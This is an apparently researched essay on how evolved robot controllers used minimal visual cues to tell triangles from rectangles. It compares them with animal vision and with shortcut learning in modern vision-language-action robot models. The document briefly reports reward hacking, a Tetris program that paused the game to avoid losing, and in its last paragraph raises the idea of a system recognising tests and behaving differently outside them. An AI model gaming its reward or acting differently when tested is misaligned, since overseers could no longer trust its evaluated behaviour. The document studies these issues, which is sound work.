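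The researchers predicted from the circuit that the robot would also approach any other bright shape whose sloping edge lit the lower pixel early enough, and would ignore upside-down and right-angled triangles. An upside-down triangle lights the upper pixel first. For a right-angled triangle standing on its base, the robot's response should depend on which way the triangle faces. With the vertical side on the right, both pixels turn bright together and the robot turns past. With the slope on the right, the lower pixel turns bright first, and the robot should approach if the slope is shallow enough. The researchers did not report trying other shapes on the wall.

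### Running the motors at the wrong speed

Smith and colleagues' tests with faster and slower motors also measured how much evolved controllers depended on timing. The two controllers that timed an upper pixel, one with gas and one without, had scored a perfect 1 at the usual speed, as had 20 randomly sampled controllers of each type. The table gives their average scores at the new speeds, before any further evolution.

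| Controllers | Double speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| GasNet with a timer | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| network without gas, with a timer | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 20 GasNets | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 20 networks without gas | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Every group lost most of its score. Most successful GasNets used closed-loop control, so the random sample probably consisted largely of controllers that kept using vision. If so, continuous vision did not prevent the loss. Vision can correct a robot's course only if the controller responds correctly to the image, and cues such as which pixel turns bright first, and by how long, change with the speed of the turn.

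Before evolution resumed, only the GasNet timer at quarter speed scored significantly better than its counterpart without gas. Gas helped more once evolution began adjusting the controllers to the new speed, most of all for the timers. In the random samples, the median recovery at double speed took 36 generations with gas and 49 without. At quarter speed, it took 13 with gas and 21 without.

In *Temporally adaptive networks*, Smith and colleagues also tried a task with no robot. Networks of four units had to produce a repeating pattern, such as ten ones followed by four zeros, for 200 time steps. They did 50 runs with gas and 50 without for each of four patterns. For the pattern of ten ones and four zeros, the runs with gas needed 18,000 evaluations on average, and the runs without gas needed 36,000. The other patterns gave similar ratios.

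The researchers then used the successful networks as starting points for evolving the other patterns. The networks with gas again evolved faster every time. But in several cases, starting from a working network was not significantly faster than starting from random ones, and in some it was slower. This doesn't fit well with the theory that gas helps by making an existing rhythm easy to retune. Gas may help just as much in finding a rhythm in the first place.

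Magg and Philippides tested the theory on a task that needed neither a timer nor a rhythm, in which a robot had to catch falling circles and avoid diamonds. None of the successful GasNets they analysed contained a timer or a pulse circuit, and GasNets lost their usual advantage over CTRNNs. The CTRNNs did equally well when the researchers stopped evolution from adjusting how quickly each unit responded, which suggests that fine control of timing did not help on this task. The result fits the theory, although much of the GasNets' disadvantage came from their coarse connection strengths. Magg had also compared the two types of network on a simple rhythm task, where GasNets did better on one pattern and CTRNNs on another.

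## Did these robots perceive shape?

The triangle controllers could tell one white triangle from one white rectangle, and the published tests covered little else. Whether this counts as perceiving shape depends partly on trials that nobody reported and partly on what "perceiving" should mean. Researchers who study animal vision have faced the same problem for about a century, and their tests provide a standard for judging the robots.

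### What would count as evidence?

Zoccolan (2015), in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, acknowledges that shape has no agreed definition but offers a working distinction between shape and simpler visual properties. Brightness, contrast, size and area are poor guides to an object's identity because many different objects share them. Particular arrangements of edges, corners and curves are more informative, and Zoccolan counts them as shape features. An advanced visual system can detect these features despite changes in an object's distance, angle and lighting.

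For a robot that approaches triangles, this suggests six tests:

- **size:** larger and smaller copies of the triangle
- **position:** the triangle in new places, including where the rectangle used to be
- **orientation:** tilted and upside-down triangles
- **contrast:** a dark triangle on a white wall
- **new triangles:** taller, flatter and lopsided ones
- **new distractors:** other shapes that share some of the triangle's features

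A robot needn't pass all of these tests. In the 1930s the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to jump at one of two shapes. They coped with changes of size but tolerated only limited rotation, and they failed when Lashley swapped light and dark. The pattern of successes and failures narrows down which cue an animal is using.

Two problems complicate such tests in animals. An animal that sees two shapes side by side can compare them by some simple property, such as the brightness of their lower halves, and this comparison still works when both shapes are enlarged. An animal that gets food for choosing a new shape may learn about it during the test, so it may succeed without recognising the shape. The robots avoided the second problem because nothing in their networks changed during a trial, so a single success with an unfamiliar triangle would have been informative.

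### Which tests did the robots face?

The table lists what the Sussex researchers reported for controllers that had evolved on the triangle task.

| Change | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| new starting positions | similar behaviour from many starts in 1994; success from random starts in 1998 |
| triangle and rectangle swapped | no trials reported in 1994; 195 successes out of 200 across both arrangements in 1997 |
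| flickering lamps | complete failure of the 1994 controllers; success from 1997 |
| larger or smaller triangle | no trials reported |
| tilted or upside-down triangle | no trials reported |
| dark shapes on a white wall | no trials reported |
| triangle with other proportions | no trials reported, though Jakobi's simulation distorted both targets |
| any distractor other than the rectangle | no trials reported |

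In 1994, Harvey and colleagues reported no trials with the targets swapped. This matters because the triangle may always have hung in the same place, so a controller could have steered partly by a bright stretch of wall nearby. The published account of the circuit makes this less likely, since the robot responded to the edges of the paper. But they had already seen other controllers rely on features of the arena, and a few swapped trials would have checked for this. Their earlier trials of the small-target controller with other shapes are not evidence of shape perception, because it approached every shape they tried.

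The triangle robots coped with one kind of change in size, the apparent growth of a triangle as they drove towards it. A triangle 20 cm wide takes up about 14 degrees of the view from 80 cm away and about 53 degrees from 20 cm. A smaller triangle would have changed the view in a different way. Because the robot's mirror stayed at the same height, a small triangle standing on the floor would have appeared lower in the picture than a large one.

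A hypothetical example shows why testing new distractors would also have been important. Suppose a controller uses the order strategy, with pixels that land 5 and 15 cm up the wall from 80 cm away. If the tall rectangle were replaced with one 20 cm wide but only 11 cm high, the lower pixel would stay on white paper for about 14 degrees of the robot's turn while the upper pixel fell only on dark wall. In the GasNet that drove to the triangle without looking, this combination starts the approach, so the robot would probably treat the short rectangle as a triangle.

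The robot might also drive to a small triangle 11 cm high, because it responded to anything white low down with darkness above. An experimenter who tried only the small triangle could wrongly conclude that the robot recognised triangles of different sizes.

### Rats that looked at the lower half

Rats can use a similar cue. Minini and Jeffery, whose experiment Zoccolan reviewed, trained rats to choose between a white square and a white triangle on a black touchscreen. The triangle pointed downwards, and the two shapes had the same area and brightness. The rats still chose correctly when the experimenters rotated both shapes by up to 50 or 60 degrees, which looked like good evidence that the rats recognised the shapes.

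Other changes suggested a simpler explanation, that the rats relied on the amount of white in the lower part of the screen. The square had more white there than the downward-pointing triangle. When Minini and Jeffery moved only the square upwards, removing this difference, performance fell to about chance. When they moved only the triangle upwards, the square still had more white there, and the rats did as well as before. When they turned the triangle point upwards and stood the square on one corner, the rats systematically chose the wrong shape.

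Minini and Jeffery concluded that the rats were comparing the area of bright pixels low on the screen. Zoccolan thought this went slightly too far. If the rats had used only this cue, raising the square should have made them prefer the wrong shape, but their accuracy fell only to chance. In the trials where they did choose wrongly, the bottom of each shape had also come to look like the bottom of the other, so edge direction may have played a part.

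Rats appear to use shape when a task requires it. Simpson and Gaffan gave them a choice between a scene that stayed the same and one that changed on every trial. The rats still succeeded when the objects in the two scenes matched in area, brightness and total light. They did worse when the objects belonged to the same class of shape, such as two ellipses, which suggests that they had been using shape.

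Every triangle run with the gantry robots used one kind of distractor, a rectangle as tall as the triangle. Controllers could succeed with a cue that distinguished those two shapes, and selection did not favour a more general one. No run required controllers to recognise triangles more broadly, so the results do not show that small networks are incapable of it.

### Cliff and Noble's argument

In 1997 Cliff and Noble approached the subject from the other direction, by asking whether anything inside such a controller represents what it sees. They were arguing against a view of vision that owed a great deal to the neuroscientist David Marr. In Marr's theory, vision turns a flat image into a description of solid objects in four stages:

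1. The image records the intensity of light at each point.
2. The "primal sketch" marks where the intensity changes and how those changes are arranged.
3. The "2½-D sketch" gives the rough depth and orientation of visible surfaces from the viewer's position.
4. The 3D model describes the shapes of objects independently of the viewer.

Other processes can then compare the finished model with a library of stored shapes. A robot built this way would work out the outline of each target, identify one as a triangle and plan a route to it.

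Marr drew on experiments in which Shepard and Metzler asked volunteers whether two line drawings showed the same solid object from different angles. The time they needed rose in proportion to the angle between the two views, as if they were turning a model of the object in their heads.

Cliff and Noble saw evolved robots as a way to test whether vision has to work like this. An engineer who builds a system in separate modules needs representations to pass information between them. An evolved controller doesn't have to be built that way, so researchers have to look inside it to find out whether it uses representations. As far as Cliff and Noble knew, no analysis had found a controller that built a model of its surroundings and acted on it.

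Their main example was the simulated robot that drove to the centre of a round room. Its network settled into particular patterns of activity at the centre, but it did not store a record of how the centre should look or make comparisons with one. They listed the triangle controller among their evolved machines but did not analyse it. The short 1994 account of that controller supports them, since it describes no stored triangle either, but it is weaker evidence than the detailed work on the room-centring robots.

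### Two wires in a box

Cliff and Noble illustrated the argument with two imaginary vehicles adapted from a 1984 book by Valentino Braitenberg. Each has two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back. Vehicle A turns towards a lamp and speeds up until it hits the lamp. Vehicle B turns away from the lamp, moving quickly at first and then gradually slowing to a halt.

Two wires, each with an amplifier, connect each vehicle's sensors to its motors. In vehicle A the wires cross, so a lamp on the left drives the right wheel faster and turns the vehicle left, towards the light. As it gets closer, both sensors receive more light and both wheels speed up. In vehicle B each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, so the same lamp turns it to the right, and the wheels slow down as the light fades. An engineer who saw only this behaviour might wrongly suppose that each vehicle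 measures the two light levels, compares them with stored values and calculates a command for the motors.

Both designs would produce the behaviour, so observers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a machine uses representations. Cliff and Noble thought researchers often posit representations only because they have not yet found the mechanism. They argued that once the mechanism is known, the word "representation" is no longer needed to explain the behaviour.

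### Who would read the representation?

They next drew on an argument by Inman Harvey, one of the gantry's builders, that representing involves four things: P is used by Q to represent R to S. For example, English writers (Q) use the letters "mast" (P) to represent a pole on a ship (R) to English readers (S). Writers of Serbo-Croat use the same letters for ointment or lard, so the letters alone do not determine what they represent.

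Scientists can say that a pattern of activity in a network represents a triangle to them. To say that it represents a triangle to the robot, they have to identify what inside the robot reads the pattern. If that reader must understand the pattern as a person understands a word, the explanation assumes a small observer inside the robot, whose understanding also needs explaining.

Cliff and Noble added that a representation must be able to misrepresent. For example, a label that reads "triangle" is wrong if the box holds rectangles. They saw no sense in which a voltage that rises whenever a sensor receives light could be wrong, because it is just an effect of the light. They held that the evolved controllers had only states of this kind.

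The GasNet robot that drove to the triangle without looking is a harder case, and it was analyzed later. A badly timed flash could turn on the switch at unit 7 and send the robot to an empty stretch of wall.

It seems natural to call this an error. Evolution kept the switch because turning it on usually led the robot to the triangle, and this history gives us a standard for judging when the switch goes wrong. The circuit also has a unit that can fill the place of Harvey's reader, the one that brakes the left wheel and stops braking in response to unit 7. This unit doesn't need to understand anything, so there is no endless series of observers.

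But this standard may be too easy to meet. A mousetrap set off by a falling twig has also failed to do what its makers intended, but few people would say it misrepresented the twig as a mouse. The possibility of error may be necessary for representation but not sufficient.

### How far does the argument reach?

Cliff and Noble anticipated the objection that these tasks were too simple to need representations and that harder ones would require them. They disagreed, and suggested that "knowledge" and "representation" may be ideas from everyday psychology that a complete account of the mechanism would replace. This is a prediction about systems nobody had yet analysed, and the triangle task gives it little support because the triangle stayed on the wall throughout the trial, so a robot could keep looking at it.

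Jakobi's T-junction task is a better test, because the light that signalled which way to turn was gone by the time the Khepera reached the junction. Either the network's state or the robot's position had to preserve that information. The recorded behaviour is the same whether we call this a representation of the light's position or an after-effect of the light.

Cliff and Noble recognised that the choice between such descriptions depends on a definition. They asked whether researchers had failed to find representations because they hoped not to find any, and noted that many of those who evolved such robots already doubted the idea of representation. They said the field needed a procedure that an independent person could use to establish whether a system used representations. Without one, they considered arguments on both sides unsound. This concession weakens their claim that the evolved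 machines used no representations, but not their warning against reading an engineer's design into an evolved network.

### Representations made for action

The philosophers Andy Clark and Michael Wheeler proposed a weaker notion of representation that might fit simple robots better. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes their "action-oriented representations" as temporary, agent-centred maps fully determined by the action in progress. Such a map need not describe an object in a form that could be used for other activities.

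Welchman's 2008 review of Wheeler's book *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005) explains the idea through a robot whose circuits imitate those of a housefly. The robot headed for a light while avoiding obstacles. It used the apparent motion of its surroundings to make a brief "snap map" of them, which fed directly into another map that controlled the motors. Wheeler placed systems like this between machines that manipulate symbols and those that link sensing directly to movement.

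In this scheme, the 1994 triangle controller belongs near the direct end. The brightness of its two patches drove the wheels, and the movement changed as the brightness did. Unit 7 in the GasNet comes closer to an action-oriented representation, since its activity was temporary and led to a single action. But it signaled only whether to go and contained nothing like a map.

Wheeler also answered an objection based on what he called causal spread, in which a robot's success depends on its body and surroundings as well as its network. According to the objection, this leaves no reason to credit the network with representing anything. The triangle robots are a good example, because they relied on the position of their light inputs, the way they turned and the slope of the paper. Wheeler replied that inner representations can still help explain such a system if it consists of subsystems that pass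 information to one another.

Welchman doubted that evolution would usually produce such an arrangement. Adrian Thompson had evolved a circuit on a silicon chip that its maker had divided into communicating units. The evolved circuit bypassed that organisation and exploited unexplained electrical properties of the chip. The GasNet's pulse circuit and its switch had separate jobs, which looks more promising for Wheeler, but they had no direct connection and can hardly be described as exchanging information.

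### Moving to see

Another approach, active vision, treats perception as something a robot does over time. A robot that can move its camera can bring an edge to the part of the image where its network responds to edges, so it does not have to recognise a triangle wherever it appears in the image. The movement replaces some of the calculation that a stationary system would need.

At Lausanne, Kato and Floreano evolved a program to tell triangles from squares. The shapes were 20 to 100 pixels high and could appear anywhere in a 320-by-240-pixel image. The program received the image through a movable grid of nine light-sensitive units. At each of 50 steps, its network set where the grid would move and how much to magnify the image, and output "triangle" or "square".

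The fitness function counted correct answers at all 50 steps, so a program lost points while it was still looking for the shape. The researchers evolved populations of 100 for 150 generations and repeated the experiment five times. The best programs gave the correct final answer for every shape, whatever its size or position.

A typical program began with a fixed answer, moved the grid to the shape and slid it back and forth along one side. The program classified the shape as a square if that edge was vertical and as a triangle otherwise. Some programs used corners instead. The grid sometimes moved away from the shape afterwards, but connections between the output units preserved the answer.

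To find out how much movement helped, the Lausanne group trained networks that saw the whole image at once through a fixed grid of 192 cells. Each cell covered 20 by 20 pixels, the same area as a cell of the moving grid at its lowest magnification, which the evolved programs nearly always used. The group trained versions with 0, 5, 10 and 15 hidden units, five times each. None did better than chance.

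The result shows how much movement can simplify the problem for a very small network. It doesn't show that movement is necessary, because the fixed networks also differed in how they learned, and the researchers accepted that another design might succeed. Modern image-recognition networks identify shapes in still pictures.

These programs handled images that varied in size and position, two of the tests that the gantry robots never faced. They did so using a network that could recognise an edge only in a particular part of its view. The researchers did not test rotated shapes, and a rule that treats any vertical edge as a square would misclassify a tilted square.

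The Lausanne group found similar strategies in other tasks. One program drove a simulated car on mountain roads at least as well as practised human drivers on the same circuits. It kept the edge of the road in one part of its view and steered according to how far it had to move its gaze to keep it there. A real robot with a swivelling camera avoided the white walls of an arena by watching where they met the dark floor.

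Agents with very small networks can also tell objects apart by moving. In *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, Candadai Vasu and Izquierdo (2017) evolved simulated agents for a task like Magg and Philippides's, except that the agents had to avoid falling horizontal lines, as wide as the circles, instead of diamonds. A few units connected the sensors to the motors and communicated in brief pulses, as many nerve cells do.

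They ran evolution 100 times for each network size from one to six of these units. A single unit was never enough, but networks with two evolved to do the task as reliably as larger ones. The best agent with three units caught every circle and avoided every line. The objects fell from different horizontal positions but always had the same size and orientation. Like the gantry experiments, these runs show how simple a controller can be and still make a particular distinction. They leave open whether the agent would treat an unfamiliar circle as a circle.

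### Flies, fruit flies and a diving bird

Insects also use movement to simplify what they have to recognise. Fruit flies that have learned to tell two shapes apart turn their bodies to bring selected parts of the pattern into matching receptive fields. The Lausanne group thought its own programs behaved similarly, since they moved until an edge reached the right part of the grid. Moving this way lets a fly or a program recognise a shape in several places without a detector for each place.

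Cliff and Noble argued that animals as well as robots might manage without internal models of the world. They gave the example of flies that chase others of their own species. The chase depends on the fly's eyes, nerves, wings and body, and on the air it moves through. An observer can write equations for the target's path and the fly's own movement, but the fly need not contain anything corresponding to them.

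They made a similar case for the gannet, a seabird that dives at up to 24 metres a second and must fold its wings just before it hits the water. If a point in its view is a distance r from the centre of the expanding image and moves outwards at a speed v, then

time to contact = r / v

If a point is 10 degrees from the centre and moves outwards at 5 degrees a second, the ratio of the two is about two seconds. The bird could use this ratio without knowing its own height or speed, or building a 3D model of the sea.

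Cliff and Noble called such examples suggestive, not conclusive. Nobody had analysed a whole animal as completely as the simplest robots, and a successful shortcut for one task does not rule out richer representations in others. The chasing flies also mistakenly pursue distant birds and peas thrown by biologists, which suggests that they respond to something these targets share with other flies. Testing the triangle robots with a short white rectangle on the gantry wall could have provided similar evidence about the cue they used.

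## How close is this to shortcut learning in today's AI systems?

Driving to a short white rectangle would be a fault in a robot built to recognise triangles, but the Sussex robots had an easier task, and a rule about sloping edges was enough. Today's AI systems also learn simple rules that succeed in training, and some of those rules fail in use. Comparing them with the Sussex robots requires three terms:

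- A minimal cue is a small piece of the available information that is enough to do the task in the conditions tested.
- A shortcut is a rule that succeeds in the training conditions but fails in others where the intended ability would succeed.
- Reward hacking is behaviour that satisfies the scoring rule without achieving what its author wanted.

The two-patch rule of 1994 used a minimal cue, the slope of the triangle's side, which is a real difference between the shapes and led the robot to the right one. The same controller's dependence on steady lighting was a shortcut, because the robot failed when the lamps flickered even though the triangle was still visible. If the researchers had wanted a robot that recognised triangles in general, the two-patch rule would probably have been a shortcut too.

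The controllers' use of the faulty touch input is harder to classify, because nobody reported testing them without it. Little in the Sussex experiments counts as reward hacking, since the fitness function rewarded robots for being near the triangle, which is what the researchers wanted. Even the GasNet controller that stopped using its camera partway drove to the right target.

### How shortcut learning got its name

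*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together failures that researchers had been studying under several names. One was the tank-spotting network that Jakobi had used as a warning, a story the paper calls a legend. Another was a real network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

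Researchers demonstrated shortcut learning by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern. On pictures that broke it, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned the positions instead of the shapes.

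Counting white pixels would also have distinguished the moons from the stars, since the moons were smaller. The Sussex triangle likewise had half the area of the rectangle, so more trials with the same two pieces of paper could not have shown whether a controller was using area or edges.

Geirhos and colleagues also attributed the reality gap to shortcut learning. They noted that varying the colours, textures and lighting helps a lot. Jakobi had done something similar in 1997.

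"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines shortcuts broadly enough to include reward hacking, such as a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it could not lose. But reward hacking needs a different remedy from other shortcuts. More varied training can stop a system from relying on a misleading cue, but it would not stop the Tetris program, because pausing avoids defeat in any game. The designer has to change the scoring rule.

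### Other evolved systems that surprised their makers

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the Sussex chip that Welchman later cited against Wheeler. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one using 100 logic cells and no clock. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells at a constant value still severely impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that it acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not find out which. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved and made some errors outside it. On another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

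*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection by Lehman and colleagues, gathers first-hand accounts of evolving programs that did things their makers hadn't intended or exposed errors in their makers' code. The controllers that used the faulty touch input would belong in it. Such stories seldom appear in scientific papers, because researchers usually fix the error and move on. People remember surprises more than ordinary results, so the collection can't show how often evolution produces them.

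Reliance on very little information doesn't always make a system fragile. *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers* (Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, 2020) describes Sussex circuits of at most 256 transistors that steered a robot through a maze to a coloured target. One circuit relied mainly on a single light sensor. The robot drove in a curve until the sensor responded, probably to a group of white cylinders, and then straightened up, which brought it to the target. It still succeeded after the researchers moved the target or removed part of a barrier. Their analysis was only a "first pass" at how the circuits worked, and simplified versions did not behave quite like the originals.

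### When the camera angle replaces the instruction

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learn from recordings of robots doing tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

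To isolate a cause, the researchers further trained π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, using a real arm and two camera positions. They always paired each camera position with a different object and its instruction, then swapped the pairings to test the model. It succeeded in only 20% of the swapped trials, and often did the task that matched the camera position instead of the one in the instruction.

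They tried two remedies. Adding recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut in their tests. Generating artificial images of each scene from the opposite camera position raised success to 55%.

Xing and colleagues also worked out how strongly a camera position can give away the instruction. Suppose a dataset has two equal halves with no camera positions or instructions in common, and that within each half any position can go with any instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is

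4 / (C + 4)

where C is the variety of positions and instructions within the halves, measured in bits and added together. If each half has one position and one instruction, C is 0 and the association is 1, so the position gives the instruction away completely. With four equally common positions and four equally common instructions in each half, C is 8 and the association falls to a third.

Even then, every position shows which half of the data it comes from and so rules out all the instructions in the other half. This helps explain why the third object worked so well, since it gave the two halves something in common.

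More variety can also make shortcut learning worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. A smaller model called MiniVLA failed every crossed trial, because the extra positions gave it more ways to identify the task without using the instruction.

### How much does varied training help?

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on ten models. They started from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and changed one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the camera position or the wording of the instruction. One of the models, π0, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks, but in only 15.8% when the camera was moved and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

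The closest parallel to the Sussex lamps comes from OpenVLA, a model that saw the scene through one fixed camera. Its success rate fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting changed. The success rate of a later version, which also had a camera on the robot's wrist, fell only from 97.1% to 85.8%. The researchers attributed this to the wrist camera's close view, which changed less with the light. Changing where a robot looks can therefore make it more robust, as can changing how it processes what it sees.

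Several models seemed to cope well with reworded instructions because they made little use of the words. When the researchers gave no instruction at all, the wrist-camera model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the models tended to go for the original object.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of the wrist-camera model on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Overall success on the altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with the camera moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose.

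Newer tests suggest that the weakness persists. *LIBERO-MOR*, published in November 2026, reports that seven models kept between 50% and 65% of their normal success when conditions changed. The normal scores also did not reliably predict which model would do better under the changed conditions. The model AVA-VLA beat CogACT by 95% to 94% on the unaltered tasks but lost by 49.7% to 58.3% on the altered ones.

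These percentages measure fragility, but only some of that fragility comes from shortcuts. Blurring an image may remove information that any robot would need. The crossed trials are better evidence of shortcuts, because the robot competently carries out the wrong task even though the instruction is still clear.

### Same recordings, different rules

Training data alone do not determine whether a model learns a shortcut. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. They then swapped the camera positions and counted how often each model attempted the task that matched the camera position instead of the one it was instructed to do.

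They also tried a remedy they called task scrubbing. During training, an extra network learns to predict the task from the model's processed images alone, while the model learns to process images in a way that makes this prediction harder. The processed images become a less reliable guide to the task, so the instruction becomes easier to use than the images. The table gives averages over three training runs.

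| Model | Success, original pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Crossed trials that followed the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0 with scrubbing | 69% | 48% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| π0.5 with scrubbing | 45% | 28% | 28% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with scrubbing | 74% | 73% | 0% |

SmolVLA is much smaller than the other two, yet it never followed the camera. When the researchers replaced its pretrained image-and-language network with the one π0 uses, it became prone to the shortcut. What a network learns before it controls a robot can therefore affect which cue it picks up later. Although the original SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it succeeded in only 10% of crossed trials before scrubbing.

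Scrubbing was not reliable for π0.5, the successor to π0. It worked in two training runs, but in the third the model still followed the camera in about 90% of crossed trials.

The researchers repeated the test on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, a purple cup and a blue towel in the background always went with the left, and a green cup and a plain background with the right. One variant of SmolVLA succeeded in all 40 trials that kept these pairings, so testing only those would not have revealed a problem. It failed all 40 trials that crossed them, each time choosing the side that had gone with the cup and background in training. After scrubbing, a newly trained version succeeded in all 40 crossed trials.

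### Finding a cue inside a large network

The Sussex researchers could trace a cue through about ten units by hand. π0.5 has about three billion adjustable numbers, so researchers have to work with the combined activity of large groups of units. Gerigk and colleagues compared a model's activity in a crossed trial with two reference patterns from ordinary trials. One pattern came from the task in the instruction, and the other from the task that matched the camera. They calculated

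m = (distance to the instructed task's pattern − distance to the camera's pattern) / distance between the two patterns

A positive m means the activity is closer to the pattern for the camera. Across 21 combinations of model and camera position, models with a higher m tended to follow the camera more often. The researchers could therefore estimate, without running the robot, how likely a model was to take the shortcut.

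In a test loosely similar to the Sussex deletions, they then blocked image information from reaching the movement-planning part of the network, one layer at a time, and measured how m changed. In the early layers, the images pushed the activity towards the camera's task. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this. In the models that took the shortcut, the correction was weak or went the wrong way.

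A more obvious measure, a score for the influence of language, was misleading. When the researchers trained some models to attend less to images, the score rose above 90% in all of them, which suggested that the problem was solved. But π0 still followed the camera in 68% of crossed trials, and π0.5 in 79%.

A network can also contain information that doesn't affect what the robot does. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) used a model's internal activity to identify, with over 99% accuracy, which type of instruction it had received. But when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

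Their main experiment tested what the later layers of these models represent. They recorded the layers' activity while π0.5 did one task, then inserted it into the same layers while the model faced a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 episodes, the robot's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time. On a real arm, they also moved the original object by 10 to 15 cm before inserting the activity. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, even when nothing was there.

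Grant and colleagues concluded that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions, which they said explains why it so often fails when an object is moved. The experiment does not fully support that explanation. Without the inserted activity, the real arm went to the object's new position. Replaying the 1994 robot's wheel commands would also have sent it along its old path, even though it normally steered by sight. The result shows that these layers specify where to move, but the model may update that position from the camera image.

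The same researchers found limits to the sparse autoencoder, a popular tool that uses a second network to describe a model's activity as a small number of features, which people can try to interpret. They averaged π0.5's activity over its planned movements, reconstructed it with the autoencoder and put the reconstruction back into the model. Success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction was more than 95% accurate by the usual measure. Averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

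Removing a single feature often had no effect, probably because several features did the same job. Deleting parts one at a time, as the Sussex researchers did, is therefore less informative in a large network, where a part may seem unnecessary only because others can replace it.

In the clearest successes, researchers already knew which cue to look for. Gerigk and colleagues had themselves built the link between camera and task into the training data. Xing and colleagues showed that models trained on the large Open X-Embodiment collection take shortcuts, but could not say which cues those models use.

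Outside robotics, researchers inspecting trained systems have sometimes found cues that nobody planted. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that methods for explaining a network's decisions have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in accurate models. A simpler method is to remove the evidence a system should need. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes COVID-19 classifiers that did just as well when researchers covered the lungs in the X-rays, and an Alzheimer's classifier that was nearly 100% accurate when given only the silent parts of recordings. This test shows that a system is using the wrong evidence but doesn't identify that evidence.

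### What good behaviour in tests can show

These cases support a general argument about any system that people produce by selection or training. The process favours systems with high scores, and a score depends only on behaviour in the conditions tested. If the intended rule and a shortcut produce the same behaviour in those conditions, they get the same score, so a high score does not show which one the system has learned. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly advised researchers not to credit a network with an advanced ability if a shortcut would explain its results.

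Testing is still useful despite this argument, because a crossed trial can rule out a particular shortcut. Jakobi's controller succeeded 195 times under flickering lamps, which showed that it did not need steady light. But each test rules out only the cues it changes, so someone has to think of the cue or vary it by chance.

A model can also seem robust for the wrong reason. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that rewording the instruction changed the success rate of a model called ACT by less than 1%, probably because ACT ignored the instruction. Another model, π0.5, did much worse when its instructions changed, so comparing only how far their scores fell would have made ACT seem better with language.

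The Sussex robots only provide an easy-to-follow example of shortcut learning; the evidence for shortcuts in large models comes from tests of those models. A controller with two brightness values and ten units had little room for anything except a simple rule, whereas a large network could learn the intended one, so the 1994 robot is a poor basis for estimating how common shortcuts are today. But a larger network also has room for more shortcuts. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiment, the smallest of the three models in the table was the only one that did not follow the camera.

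The researchers could explain their robots once they examined them, so selection does not necessarily make a system impossible to understand. Small size made this easier but did not guarantee it, since Thompson could not fully explain a circuit with only 32 working cells. Even when the Sussex researchers understood a circuit, they could not always predict how it would behave in a new room. Researchers can already inspect a large model to test whether it uses a suspected cue, but they cannot yet list all the cues it uses.

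The most important difference is that the Sussex robots had no aims to hide. Their controllers received a few brightness values and touch signals, with nothing to distinguish a scored trial from any other run. The robots failed visibly when the lamps flickered. They are evidence that a system can pass its tests by accident, using a rule its makers did not intend. To pass on purpose and then behave differently, a system would have to recognise a test and have some reason to treat it as one, and the experiments give no evidence that a system would do this.
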